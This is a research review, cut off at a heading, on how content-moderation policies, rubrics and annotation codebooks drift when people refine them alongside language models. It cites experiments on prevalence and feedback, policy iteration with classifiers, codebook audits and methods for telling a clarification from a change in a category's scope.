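Here $H$ is the share of true members that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of non-members that the person accepts, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A higher $c$ means the person is stricter. Someone who accepts 69% of members and 31% of non-members has a criterion $c$ of 0. If $c$ rose to 0.5 and they could still tell members from non-members equally well, they would accept about 50% of members and 16% of non-members.

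In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected over 300,000 decisions from 803 users of a medical image-labeling app, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles in blocks of 80 images. Melanomas made up 50% of some blocks and 20% of others, with or without feedback. With feedback, people were clearly stricter about calling a lesion a melanoma when melanomas were rarer. Without it, the average criterion was 0.34 at the higher prevalence and 0.31 at the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance.

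Feedback also had a lasting effect. After a block with feedback, people were stricter in the next block if they had seen few melanomas and more lenient if they had seen many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it showed no sign of fading when people waited hours or days between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. Wolfe compares the effect to education, since people seem to learn a standard and keep it.

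Expertise may reduce these shifts but doesn't remove them. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals tried to identify blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukemia, in images of white blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast cell when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, but the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

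Some of the novices did the task with feedback first. When the feedback stopped and the share of blast cells returned to 50%, they were still strict (average criterion 0.89) and did not relax over the next 120 images. Reviewers trained with feedback on one mix of posts might similarly keep a standard that no longer fits when their queue changes.

Categories therefore widen less reliably in experiments without feedback than they narrow in experiments with it. Lyu and colleagues note that widening has been clearest for categories without a sharp standard, such as "blue" or "unethical", though nobody has tested this difference systematically. Hate speech also lacks a sharp standard, so it could plausibly widen too. But people who know that members of a category are rare can narrow it even without feedback, and experienced reviewers usually know that violations are rare.

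### Changing the mix of feedback items

Teams that manage labelers often mix items with known answers into the work to give feedback and check quality. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether the makeup of these items matters. In their field experiment, 290 people looked for blast cells on the same medical app. About a third of the images came with feedback. The researchers varied only the share of these images that showed blast cells, setting it at either 20% or 50%. Among the images without feedback, the share was always 20%.

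With 20%, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the images without feedback, and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blast cells on the same images but wrongly flagged more healthy cells, so the two error rates were closer.

A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that reviewers share. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the images showed blast cells. Individual students missed 51% of those images, and majorities of seven missed even more. The effect is stronger for harder cases. If each reviewer independently recognized a coded insult 30% of the time, a majority of seven would recognize it only 13% of the time.

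A classifier trained on such labels also inherits much of the bias. In the field experiment, combined yes-or-no labels from nine people who had seen few blast cells in their feedback missed 28% of the blast cells. Neural networks trained on these labels missed 24% of the blast cells in new images. In a refinement loop, reviewers who became stricter could pass their standard to the model in the same way.

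Epping and colleagues reduced the misses by asking people for probabilities and then correcting them. The correction changes the odds, which are the probability that a cell is a blast cell divided by the probability that it isn't. If $o$ stands for the original odds, the corrected odds are

$$o_{\text{corrected}} = e^{\beta} \times o^{\alpha}$$

The images with known answers determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A positive $\beta$ raises probabilities that were too low. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1, a probability of 40% would become 64%, and a cell that people had called probably healthy would count as a blast cell.

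Correcting each person's answers separately made the misses worse in the group that saw few blast cells in its feedback. Correcting the combined answers as well reduced misses to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. For a content policy, this method would depend on what the known answers include. If all the known violations were open slurs, the correction might not suit coded insults, which people underestimate for a different reason.

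### Review queues that a classifier fills

A classifier can make violations common or rare in a review queue. If reviewers read the highest-scoring posts, most of them may be violations. If the platform removes those posts automatically and reviewers read the rest, violations may be rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe a similar effect in hospitals, where an automated analyzer often screens blood samples first, so technologists see a larger share of abnormal cells than the samples contain, and pathologists see a larger share still.

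The experiments suggest different shifts depending on the queue and on whether reviewers receive accurate feedback:

| Violations in the queue | Without feedback | With accurate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Category narrows | Category widens |
| Rare | Category widens or stays the same | Category narrows |

If the model gives most borderline posts low scores, narrowing the category would move it toward what the model detects, and widening it would move it away. After reading hundreds of high-scoring posts without feedback, many of them open slurs, a team might start to exclude comments like the comparison to vermin. If the platform removed the slurs automatically, the same reviewers might include more such comments. With accurate feedback, both predictions would reverse.

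Posts that are borderline for people are not always hard for models to classify. A mildly rude post containing a swear word may be borderline for people but easy for a model to detect. A coded insult may be obviously hateful to a reviewer who knows the code and look harmless to one who doesn't. The dots varied along a single scale from purple to blue, so broadening the category always added the next most similar dots. Broadening the category of rude posts might add milder insults but still leave out every coded one.

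The size of the effect on a real platform is also uncertain. The lowest prevalence in the experiments with dots, lesions and cells was 6%, while Facebook reported about 0.1% for hate speech in 2020. Reviewers who read random posts to measure prevalence may therefore miss more than the participants did, but the experiments don't establish that. The participants also didn't write definitions. Someone who becomes stricter while labeling might still write the same policy as before, particularly if they reread the old one first.

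The table also assumes that the feedback is accurate. But in a refinement loop, reviewers may take the model's agreement as confirmation even when both are wrong. Wolfe describes an experiment by Han and Dobbins in which people received this kind of false feedback on a recognition task. When the researchers told them that their misses were correct, they became stricter.

If model agreement works the same way, it would make reviewers more likely to miss the violations that the model misses, whether violations were common or rare in the queue. This extrapolates from a laboratory task to policy work, but it suggests that feedback should come from cases that experts labeled without the model's help, including violations that the model missed.

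## Are policies and rubrics rewritten to suit the models that apply them?

Until recently, a platform that wanted different decisions from its classifier usually had to label new examples and retrain it, because the classifier learned from thousands of examples that people had labeled under the policy, not from the policy's text. Models can now follow written instructions, so editing the policy is often the quickest way to change the decisions.

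OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, so that developers could keep revising the policy it applies. The model takes a policy and an item to classify, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can change it and run the model again without any training. OpenAI presents these revisions as a way to improve performance, and its diagram of the process includes a loop labeled "policy iteration".

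If a model keeps missing coded insults, a developer can raise its score against the current policy by describing the insults better or, just as easily, by deleting the clause that covers them.

OpenAI uses a similar model, Safety Reasoner, internally. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in actual use. For self-harm and biology, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then sorts it using a detailed taxonomy. OpenAI runs the small classifiers at high recall, which is sensible because content they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chooses the cases that lead to a policy change, so its account is not evidence for or against drift.

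The scope of a policy can also come from outside the loop. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI based them on research into teenagers' development. Two outside organizations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, helped decide what the policies should cover, how to structure the prompts, and how to handle edge cases. A team that later narrows one of these policies can compare the new version with the scope the outside experts helped set.

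In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) give an unusually complete record of a policy revision. They used gpt-oss-safeguard to stop programmers from sending passwords, personal data or confidential business information to AI coding tools. They wrote a policy, ran it on 435 labeled prompts, read the errors and edited the text. Three editing sessions took about 15 minutes in total and added ten lines. One new rule blocked passwords in a realistic format even if the programmer called them test data, and another blocked anything with a Korean confidentiality marking. On 927 new prompts, the final policy blocked 96.5% of those it should have blocked and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

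All the new rules were instructions to block more. Park and colleagues could see what the model was missing because people had labeled every prompt beforehand, and those labels stayed fixed. But the prompts came from templates, so the test contained only the kinds of leak that someone had thought of.

The finished policy also worked best with gpt-oss-safeguard, the model it was written for. With the same text, Ministral 8B stopped 89.7% of the sensitive prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1%. Some of these models may be worse at the task. But even gpt-oss-safeguard's figure fell, to 92.7%, when the researchers converted the policy to JSON, though a human reader would find the same rules in both versions.

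### Rules that leave little to judgment

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a small model that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, applies whatever policy it receives. To keep it from ignoring the policy and relying on a general sense of what hate speech looks like, they trained it on policies that contradict each other. One hate speech policy might ban microaggressions against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A post can violate one policy but not the other, so the model has to read the policy to get both answers right.

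This works only if each policy leads to a definite answer. If a policy bans "offensive content about protected groups", a model can apply its own definition of "offensive". Chakrabarti and colleagues prefer a policy that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the protected groups. They also left out criteria that require outside information or subjective interpretation, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

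Such rules leave a lot out. Comparing immigrants to vermin is offensive but doesn't call for violence. Whether a slur is an attack or a joke between friends can depend on what the author intended. Sycophancy would be especially hard to define this way, because an evaluator often has to know whether the user is right to decide whether the AI system was wrong to agree.

However, Chakrabarti and colleagues were writing training material, not rules for a particular platform, and nobody removed a criterion from a policy in force. The policies didn't have to be wise to be useful for training, and the team deliberately wrote versions that ranged from very permissive to very strict. The risk is that a platform might later write its own policies in this style because CoPE handles them well.

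Their method of refining the policies is the clearest evidence that people reword policies to suit a model. They had Claude 3 Opus reword a handwritten policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, then labeled the same posts under both versions. The team reviewed the posts whose labels differed and revised the policy to help SafetyKit interpret it more accurately. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

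That score compares SafetyKit with itself, so it can be high even if SafetyKit misapplies the policy in the same way each time. If SafetyKit labeled a coded insult harmless under both wordings, the team did not review the post, and it went into the training data as harmless.

The results suggest this did not badly narrow what CoPE treats as hate speech. CoPE found 93% of the hate speech in the team's own test set, whose labels came from the same process, and 88% in Ethos, an outside dataset. GPT-4o found 78% in each. CoPE did worse on harassment than on other kinds of harm, with an F1 score of 0.73, and the researchers don't know whether the cause is the data or the difficulty of the category. One possible reason is that harassment often depends on the history between two people, which a single message doesn't show.

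### Rubrics for the behavior of AI systems

People who evaluate AI models have a similar problem when they search transcripts for a behavior such as cheating. Transluce, an AI research lab, makes a tool for this called Docent. A user of its rubric refinement feature first describes a behavior in ordinary words. An AI agent then samples transcripts from the user's collection, proposes a rubric, points out edge cases and asks questions. It revises the rubric based on the user's answers or on labels the user has corrected. Once the user is satisfied, an LLM judge applies the rubric to the whole collection, and the user can count the matches.

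Transluce says it offers the feature partly because people often recognize cheating more easily than they can describe it, and may need to see examples before they understand what they want to measure. It also says that LLM judges take rubrics literally and can give a phrase weight the user didn't intend. In a single conversation with the agent, the user may therefore both change their idea of cheating and reword the rubric to suit the judge. Afterward, they may find it hard to tell which edits were made for which reason.

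Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as a primary workflow, but keeps the documentation for users who already have rubrics. In place of rubric refinement, the Docent plugin generates "Reading steps" inside an "Analysis Plan", which the user reviews and edits directly.

Some other methods mostly add to a rubric. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model revises a rubric using experts' comments on a system's outputs. The model keeps or strengthens every original criterion and adds new ones only where the comments reveal a gap. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also reports that criteria drawn from model outputs tended to expand the rubrics, for example by requiring evidence or practical feasibility.

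If a good answer has to meet every criterion in a rubric, adding a criterion narrows the category of good answers. But these methods at least don't remove a criterion because a model has trouble applying it.

### The tutoring codebook

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested several ways of revising a codebook for models. They worked with two education experts who were sorting what math tutors say into 29 teaching moves, plus "none". The experts had a first codebook by January 2026. They then labeled more utterances, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook. By July they had a final version and 4,032 new labels they agreed on.

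The researchers then went back to the January codebook to see whether models could help experts improve it faster. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. For each utterance $u$, the researchers measured how much the models disagreed:

$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. $D(u)$ is the entropy of the models' votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 when all six models choose the same label, 0.25 when one differs from the other five, 0.39 when they split three to three, and 1 when each chooses a different label.

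The experts gave feedback on the disagreements in three ways:

- **Editing proposed revisions.** GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook entries, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes.
- **Answering questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol wrote questions about the unclear rules, such as how to distinguish one move from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook from their answers.
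- **Labeling and explaining.** Each expert labeled 60 contested utterances and explained each choice, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook from their labels and explanations.

The six models then used each codebook to label the 4,032 utterances on which the experts had agreed. He and colleagues combined the models' labels in eight ways and averaged the results:

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
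|---|---|---|
| January codebook | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited proposed revisions (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labeled and explained cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final codebook | Six-month project | 57.8% |

This doesn't mean that three hours of work can replace six months, because the same two experts explained the contested cases after finishing the project and drew on everything they had learned from it. They also did the three tasks in the same order, with labeling last, and may have improved with practice. More likely, the experts' own codebook didn't convey all their knowledge to the models, and their explanations let GPT-5.6 Sol convey more of it.

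Having experts edit a model's proposals hardly helped. He et al. suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose, and the experts' edits evidently didn't correct enough of the guesses. The most accurate codebook came from the task in which the experts judged actual cases without seeing any model's answer, which also gave a model the least opportunity to influence their judgment.

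### What the expert labels can settle

The experts agreed on the 4,032 labels as part of a separate project and didn't change a label once they had agreed on it, so the revised codebooks' higher scores can't come from experts adjusting the labels to fit the models. The models under test also didn't choose the utterances, so anything they missed counted against them.

But a codebook could improve overall and still lose a rare category. If only 20 of the 4,032 utterances contained a particular teaching move, a codebook that missed all of them would lose just half a percentage point of accuracy, while the best codebook gained 11.5 points over the January version. He and colleagues also reported results for three groups of ten labels, and the best codebook improved all three. The largest gain was for the labels on which the models disagreed most, whose F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57. That is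 reassuring, but a group's score can still rise when one of its ten labels is lost.

A correct label also doesn't show that the model followed the written rule. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce old labels without applying the researcher's intended definition, particularly if the definition has changed since people made the labels. For example, a model might recognize a teaching move from its name alone, a possibility Tai and Li also raise. The team could then narrow the written definition without changing the score.

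The experts kept their early labels as the codebook evolved, so some labels may reflect an understanding that the experts later revised. Only models used the revised codebooks. He and colleagues warn that a codebook optimized for language models may be harder for people to read or use. A person who relied on it might draw the boundaries differently.

### When people change the labels too

In other projects, the answer key changes along with the rules. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, studied about 3,000 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software. In them, members discussed whether projects had succeeded after a trial period. GPT-4o labeled each email for six themes, such as how well a project's mentors had done their job.

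GPT-4o did well on a test set of 120 emails, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 1.00. For each theme, one of the researchers then checked 60 emails that GPT-4o had flagged in the full collection. Depending on the theme, between 8% and 53% of these emails did not fit it.

Some of these errors involved emails that the original codebook and answer key did not clearly cover. In these emails, people argued about whether a criterion should be considered at all, for example whether a supposed policy was really a requirement, instead of using it to judge the project. The researchers decided that such emails should not count, tightened the human coding rules and corrected some of the expert labels.

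This resembles the feared refinement loop, since people read what a model had flagged and then narrowed the category. They checked only flagged emails, so they could find false alarms but not misses. However, GPT-4o had easily found the emails that were later excluded. The researchers excluded those emails because they didn't fit the research question, and needed a second GPT-4o prompt to filter them out. The narrowing therefore moved the category away from what the model first detected.

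Changing the rules also makes progress harder to measure. With the second prompt, the F1 score for mentoring rose from 0.55 to 0.79. The researchers scored both prompts under the tightened rule but wrote the first one before adopting that rule, so some of the gain could come from the rule change. That share is probably small, because most of the errors on mentoring were plain misreadings of the codebook.

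Dunivin and colleagues argue that researchers should also correct the expert labels when a model detects something a tired human coder missed. Such corrections could widen a category that people had applied too narrowly, but they also let the model influence the standard by which people judge its labels. The researcher who checked the emails read GPT-4o's reasons for its labels. The rule was to judge only the email itself, but the team acknowledges that some anchoring may remain.

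### Codebooks written from a model's reasoning

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used models' reasoning to rewrite codebooks for rating stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. A model reasoned through and rated each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human rating. A language model then turned a sample of these attempts into step-by-step instructions and a more detailed rubric.

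If none of the 16 attempts matched the human rating, the item contributed nothing to the new codebook. A rewritten definition can therefore neglect what the model can't recognize. For example, if people found a story engaging because of its dry humor, but the model didn't recognize that, the new codebook would be less likely to mention that kind of humor.

The average results don't suggest serious harm. Zhang and colleagues gave the new codebooks to four models and compared their ratings with people's on items not used in the rewriting. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank items and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. On average, tau rose from 0.32 to 0.36 with codebooks based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and to 0.34 with those based on gpt-oss-120b's. But for three of the five datasets, the researchers had removed the items on which human raters disagreed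 most, so the test included few of the most contested cases.

Under the new codebooks, the models also agreed with each other slightly more on average. On how engaging a story was, however, they agreed with each other less and with people more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original codebook may have led the models to share a bias.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and general dialogue. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, giving it the judges' reasons but no human labels.

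For the news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. When Claude instead rewrote the same number of other clauses, the judges agreed with each other less than they did after the targeted edits. They agreed slightly more with the experts, but that difference could be due to chance. On the other two datasets, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

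Han and Kim's explanation is that Claude could not know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts held, so it could make the clause clearer by choosing a reading that the judges shared but the experts did not. They recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The tutoring study supports this recommendation. Accuracy did not improve when GPT-5.6 Sol resolved the disagreements alone, but it rose by 11.5 points when the experts decided the cases.

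### Refining without an answer key

Many people who revise a prompt or policy have no fixed labels to check it against. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to each write a prompt that would make GPT-4o rate the sentiment of COVID-19 tweets as they would, on a five-point scale. Each participant read GPT-4o's ratings of a sample, revised the prompt and repeated this at least four times. At the end, each participant rated 50 new tweets by hand, and the researchers tested all of that person's prompts against these ratings.

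After four revisions, accuracy improved for nine people, declined for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%, or about half a tweet out of 50. With so few tweets, some of the individual changes are probably noise. Still, people's revisions didn't reliably bring the model closer to what they wanted.

The number of tweets people saw may have mattered. Accuracy improved for six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round, but for only three of the ten who received 10 tweets.

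Eight people also saw GPT-4o's explanations for its ratings, and only two of them had better prompts by the end, compared with seven of the 12 who saw no explanations. The eight happened to start with more accurate prompts, so they had less room to improve. But their own final ratings were also more alike, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19 in the other group. He, Naphade and Huang suggest that the explanations encouraged people to adopt the model's way of rating, when they were meant to be teaching the model theirs.

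As in the Agile Modeling study, people provided the labels used for scoring only at the end, so a better score could reflect a change in their own standards. The researchers mention an earlier study of personal social media filters in which people labeled their examples before using the system. Because each design collects labels at only one point in time, neither can distinguish the effect of a better prompt from that of a change in people's standards.

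*CoReflect* (2026) describes a system that revises rubrics for judging conversations over several rounds. In each round, people and an LLM judge both applied the current rubric to check the results. Rising agreement would suggest that the rubric has become easier to apply consistently, but it would not show that the rubric still measures everything the first version was meant to cover.

### Clearer rules or lost context?

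This evidence may mean that rules written for models are just clearer rules, which people need too. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms already write their policies as near-mechanical codes and mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion, because thousands of them have to reach the same decisions. If so, platforms were giving up context for consistency long before they used language models. PolicyGuard's new rule about test passwords would probably have helped a human reviewer as much as it helped the model.

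Teams may instead lose rules that depend on context because models apply them badly. CoPE's training policies left out intent and truth, and Zhang and colleagues' method discarded items whose ratings the model couldn't reproduce, but neither case involved a team dropping a rule it had been enforcing. The closest observed example is the EvalGen participants who deleted criteria when the tool couldn't produce a good check for them.

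Which reading fits may depend on the rule. If a model misapplies a rule about something visible in the text, such as a confidentiality marking, clearer wording can help both the model and people. But rewording can't supply the information needed to apply a rule about intent or the history between two users, and a human reviewer who sees only the post lacks that information too. The team could keep such a rule and give both the model and the reviewer more context, such as the earlier messages in a conversation.

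To test the first reading directly, researchers would give people the original and revised texts and compare their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their codebooks could help human raters but did not test this. He, Zhou and colleagues leave open whether one codebook can work for both people and models.

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study in which a model chose the cases, people revised the definition over several rounds, and researchers then measured the change against an independent standard. The tutoring study had fixed expert labels, but it tested only one round of revision, with a set of labels that hardly changed. The tweet study had several rounds but no ratings from before they began, and its participants read random or consecutive tweets rather than tweets chosen by a model.

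## How can a team tell a clarification from a change in what the category covers?

Suppose a team replaces "demeaning language about immigrants" in its hate speech policy with "slurs and explicit threats against immigrants". The new wording is clearer, and reviewers will probably agree more often when they apply it, but it no longer covers comparing immigrants to vermin. To tell whether such an edit clarifies or changes the category, the team needs a record, separate from the edited text, of what it meant the category to cover.

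### Four levels of measurement

Political scientists have the same difficulty with concepts such as democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels between a general idea and the results people report about it. For hate speech, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to a term | Whatever users, lawyers and targeted groups mean by "hate speech" |
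| Systematized concept | The specific formulation that one group adopts | "Attacks on people for their religion or ethnicity, whether open or coded" |
| Indicators | The procedures for scoring cases | Labeling rules, a list of slurs, a model's prompt |
| Scores | The results for individual cases | A label on each post |

A platform's written definition usually mixes the systematized concept with indicators. It might open with a general statement about attacks on people, then list slurs and give examples. The intended category is closest to the systematized concept.

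People work down the levels as they choose a formulation, write rules and label posts, and back up when the labels lead them to revise something. Adding a newly discovered code word to the list of slurs refines an indicator, because the systematized concept already covers coded attacks. Deleting "or coded" from the definition changes the systematized concept. Debating whether mocking a religion's doctrines amounts to attacking its followers means reconsidering the background concept.

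Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the systematized concept. A validity check can therefore miss drift if the concept has changed along with the scores. Once the team deletes "or coded", for example, labels that ignore coded insults fit the concept. The team therefore has to compare each version of the concept with earlier versions. A one-sentence definition gives it little to compare. Adcock and Collier recommend a fuller account of a concept's parts and of how it differs from neighboring concepts.

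They don't think concepts should stay fixed, though. In one of their examples, some countries in Central and South America had fairly free elections, but their militaries kept control of some areas of government. Measures based only on procedures such as elections could give these countries high democracy scores, which seemed wrong to many scholars. Some of them amended the concept to require that an elected government have real power to rule. The scores prompted this change, but the scholars based it on an idea about democracy. It probably didn't make scoring easier, since scholars kept disagreeing about particular countries.

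Language models make it easier to change the concept without noticing. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) points out that AI makes it easy to generate new ways to measure something, so a researcher who picks one may be choosing among concepts. The system in *Agile Deliberation* could make such a choice automatically, because it picks the draft definition with the highest F1 score. *LLJ Cards* asks people who tune an LLM judge to record any changes they then make to their criteria, and acknowledges that they may need to change the systematized concept too. If they also record the reason for each change, a colleague can later see whether it affected only the criteria or the systematized concept as well.

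### The codebook audit

Tai and Li propose a procedure for deciding which disagreements between a model and human labels justify an edit. It starts with documents that people have already labeled, split into a development set for finding problems and a held-out set for testing the edits. It has five steps:

1. A model labels the development set using the original codebook. The researchers select a category for review if its F1 score is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.
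2. They check which other categories the model confuses it with.
3. For each major confusion, they read five to ten documents and decide what caused it.
4. They revise the entries that have wording defects, one at a time, and log the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
5. They test each version on the held-out set, without using the results to plan more edits.

The third step separates clarifications from other changes:

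| What the reviewer finds | Diagnosis | What happens to the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the human label | Model error | No edit |
| The rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different human labels | Problem with the human labels | No edit |
| The entry is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, but the existing concept settles the case | Wording defect | An edit, if the same clause causes trouble in most of the cases |
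| The existing concept doesn't settle the case | New substantive rule needed | No edit unless subject experts justify one |

If a policy clearly covers coded insults and the model misses them, the misses count as model error, so the team is not allowed to delete the clause. This rule is the audit's main protection against the category drifting toward what the model can detect.

Tai and Li first applied the audit to a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, labeled 573 development documents and did worst on "other", with an F1 score of 0.40. It put 30% of the reports that belonged there under "assassination". The entry for assassination required deliberate targeting, but a later sentence allowed the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li changed that sentence to require some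 indication that the killer had singled out the victim. They also gave "other" its own conditions, because the old entry mostly covered whatever didn't fit elsewhere.

On 1,045 held-out documents, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had edited that entry. The score for assassinations rose from 0.75 to 0.78, which could be due to chance.

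The researchers also checked whether the model was using the written entries or just the categories' names by replacing the names with codes such as "L001". The score for "other" on the development set was then 0.24 with the original codebook and 0.42 with the edited one, so the new wording contributed to the improvement.

It's debatable whether the assassination edit was only a clarification. Read literally, the old sentence covered unexplained bodies, and the new one doesn't. Tai and Li treat the old sentence as a wording defect because the definition already required deliberate targeting. The edit narrowed the category, but it moved the category closer to the human labels and further from how the model applied it, which is the opposite of drift toward what is easy to detect.

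The model had also missed many government attacks on civilians, but the audit left that category unchanged because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts had different human labels. Edits to the other entries still lowered the category's recall on the held-out set from 33% to 26%, a loss of about six documents out of 78. Some of those labels are doubtful, so the loss may not matter much. But the average F1 score across all categories barely moved, so a team that watched only the average would not have noticed the drop.

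The second application was the European Council codebook, which outsiders had applied much less consistently than the original team. On 172 development documents, the model used the category "descriptive" too often. One clause in the codebook treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but other guidance allowed speakers to claim or share credit for future actions. Tai and Li specified that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out documents, the F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for sharing credit and from 0.71 to 0.75 for claiming credit, but fell by about 0.02 for descriptive statements.

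A second model, Gemma-4-31B, had trouble with different statements, which led to a different edit. Under this edit, a statement that credited both the speaker's own government and the EU would count as sharing credit. The edit raised Gemma's score for sharing credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, and it lowered Llama's score for claiming credit by 0.054. The original codebook had no rule for joint credit, so this edit looks a lot like a new substantive rule. Tai and Li used it only to test whether edits transfer between models, but it shows how a model's errors can lead to a new rule that looks like a wording fix. Two careful reviewers could disagree about which it is.

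Higher held-out scores show only that the new wording helps a particular model reproduce the existing labels, as Tai and Li acknowledge. A team therefore can't rely on them alone to tell a clarification from a change in what the category covers. A stronger test would have people apply both versions independently. For the European Council codebook, people outside the original team would be especially useful, because their labels should move closer to the team's if the edit recorded the team's unwritten understanding.

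The test set also has to include enough documents with the problem that the edit is meant to fix. Tai and Li estimate that an edit has to correct about eight documents, without causing new errors, before a test is likely to detect the improvement. If the problem affects a share $p$ of the documents in a category, the test needs about $8/p$ documents from that category. In the invented example of open and coded violations, 40% of all violations are coded, so about 20 violations would be enough to test an edit about coded language. But only 3.4% of the violations that the model retrieved are coded, so a test set drawn from those would need about 240. If the test set contained no coded violations, the audit could not diagnose errors on them.

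### Unclear rules and unclear cases

A great many of the edits in a refinement loop may be repairs of unclear wording. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that much apparent annotation error, by people or models, comes from ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. The three researchers each labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without discussing difficult cases, and 13 language models labeled the same texts. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

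The models also had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, the models' labels matched the third coder's on 89% of the texts where the first two coders agreed, but on 66% of the texts where those two disagreed.

Nakamura and colleagues then wrote clearer rules for one of the tasks and labeled its texts again. Agreement among the three of them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the improvement may have come from writing the rules together or remembering the texts. But most of the recent models' labels also matched theirs more closely, and the models had only the new wording to work from.

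Higher agreement doesn't show that an edit was just a clarification. A rule that everyone must label unclear posts as harmless would also raise agreement, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear cases into a category can make the results less valid. It would help to check the cases on which experts already agreed, since a clarification should settle disputed cases without changing the labels of agreed ones. If every expert had labeled the comparison to vermin as hate speech, a rule that excludes it changes the category. If they had disagreed about it, the rule might be a clarification, or it might be a substantive choice that someone should make openly.

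A team can also leave disputed cases open. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range that counts all ambiguous items as non-members for the lower limit and as members for the upper limit. If a platform had 600 clear violations and 400 disputed cases among a million messages, it would report a prevalence of 0.06% to 0.10%. Excluding the disputed messages would give a single figure of 0.06%, which looks more precise but doesn't show how many cases are in dispute.

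### Mapping the labels that change

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* describes a more direct way to measure what an edit does. Subject experts relabel the existing golden set under the new policy. Pinterest then charts the "policy delta", meaning how many items moved from violation to non-violation, how many moved the other way and how many kept the same label. Each label is also tied to a fixed version of the policy.

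Policy teams see the chart before anyone changes the models or human reviewers that enforce the policy. Pinterest then scores the models and reviewers only against the new labels. The order matters because a model that had always missed coded insults would appear to improve if the new labels excluded them. The policy delta would show those insults leaving the category, as long as the golden set contained some.

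A label can change because the policy changed or because the experts' judgment did, as in Kulesza and colleagues' study. To separate the two causes, a team that relabels items under the new text could also have experts relabel some of them under the old text. Differences between the original labels and the new labels under the old text would mostly reflect the experts, while differences between the new labels under the two texts would mostly reflect the edit. Experts who hadn't taken part in the refinement would be best, since those who had might read the old text with the new one in mind.

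### Comparing the cases that stay with the cases that leave

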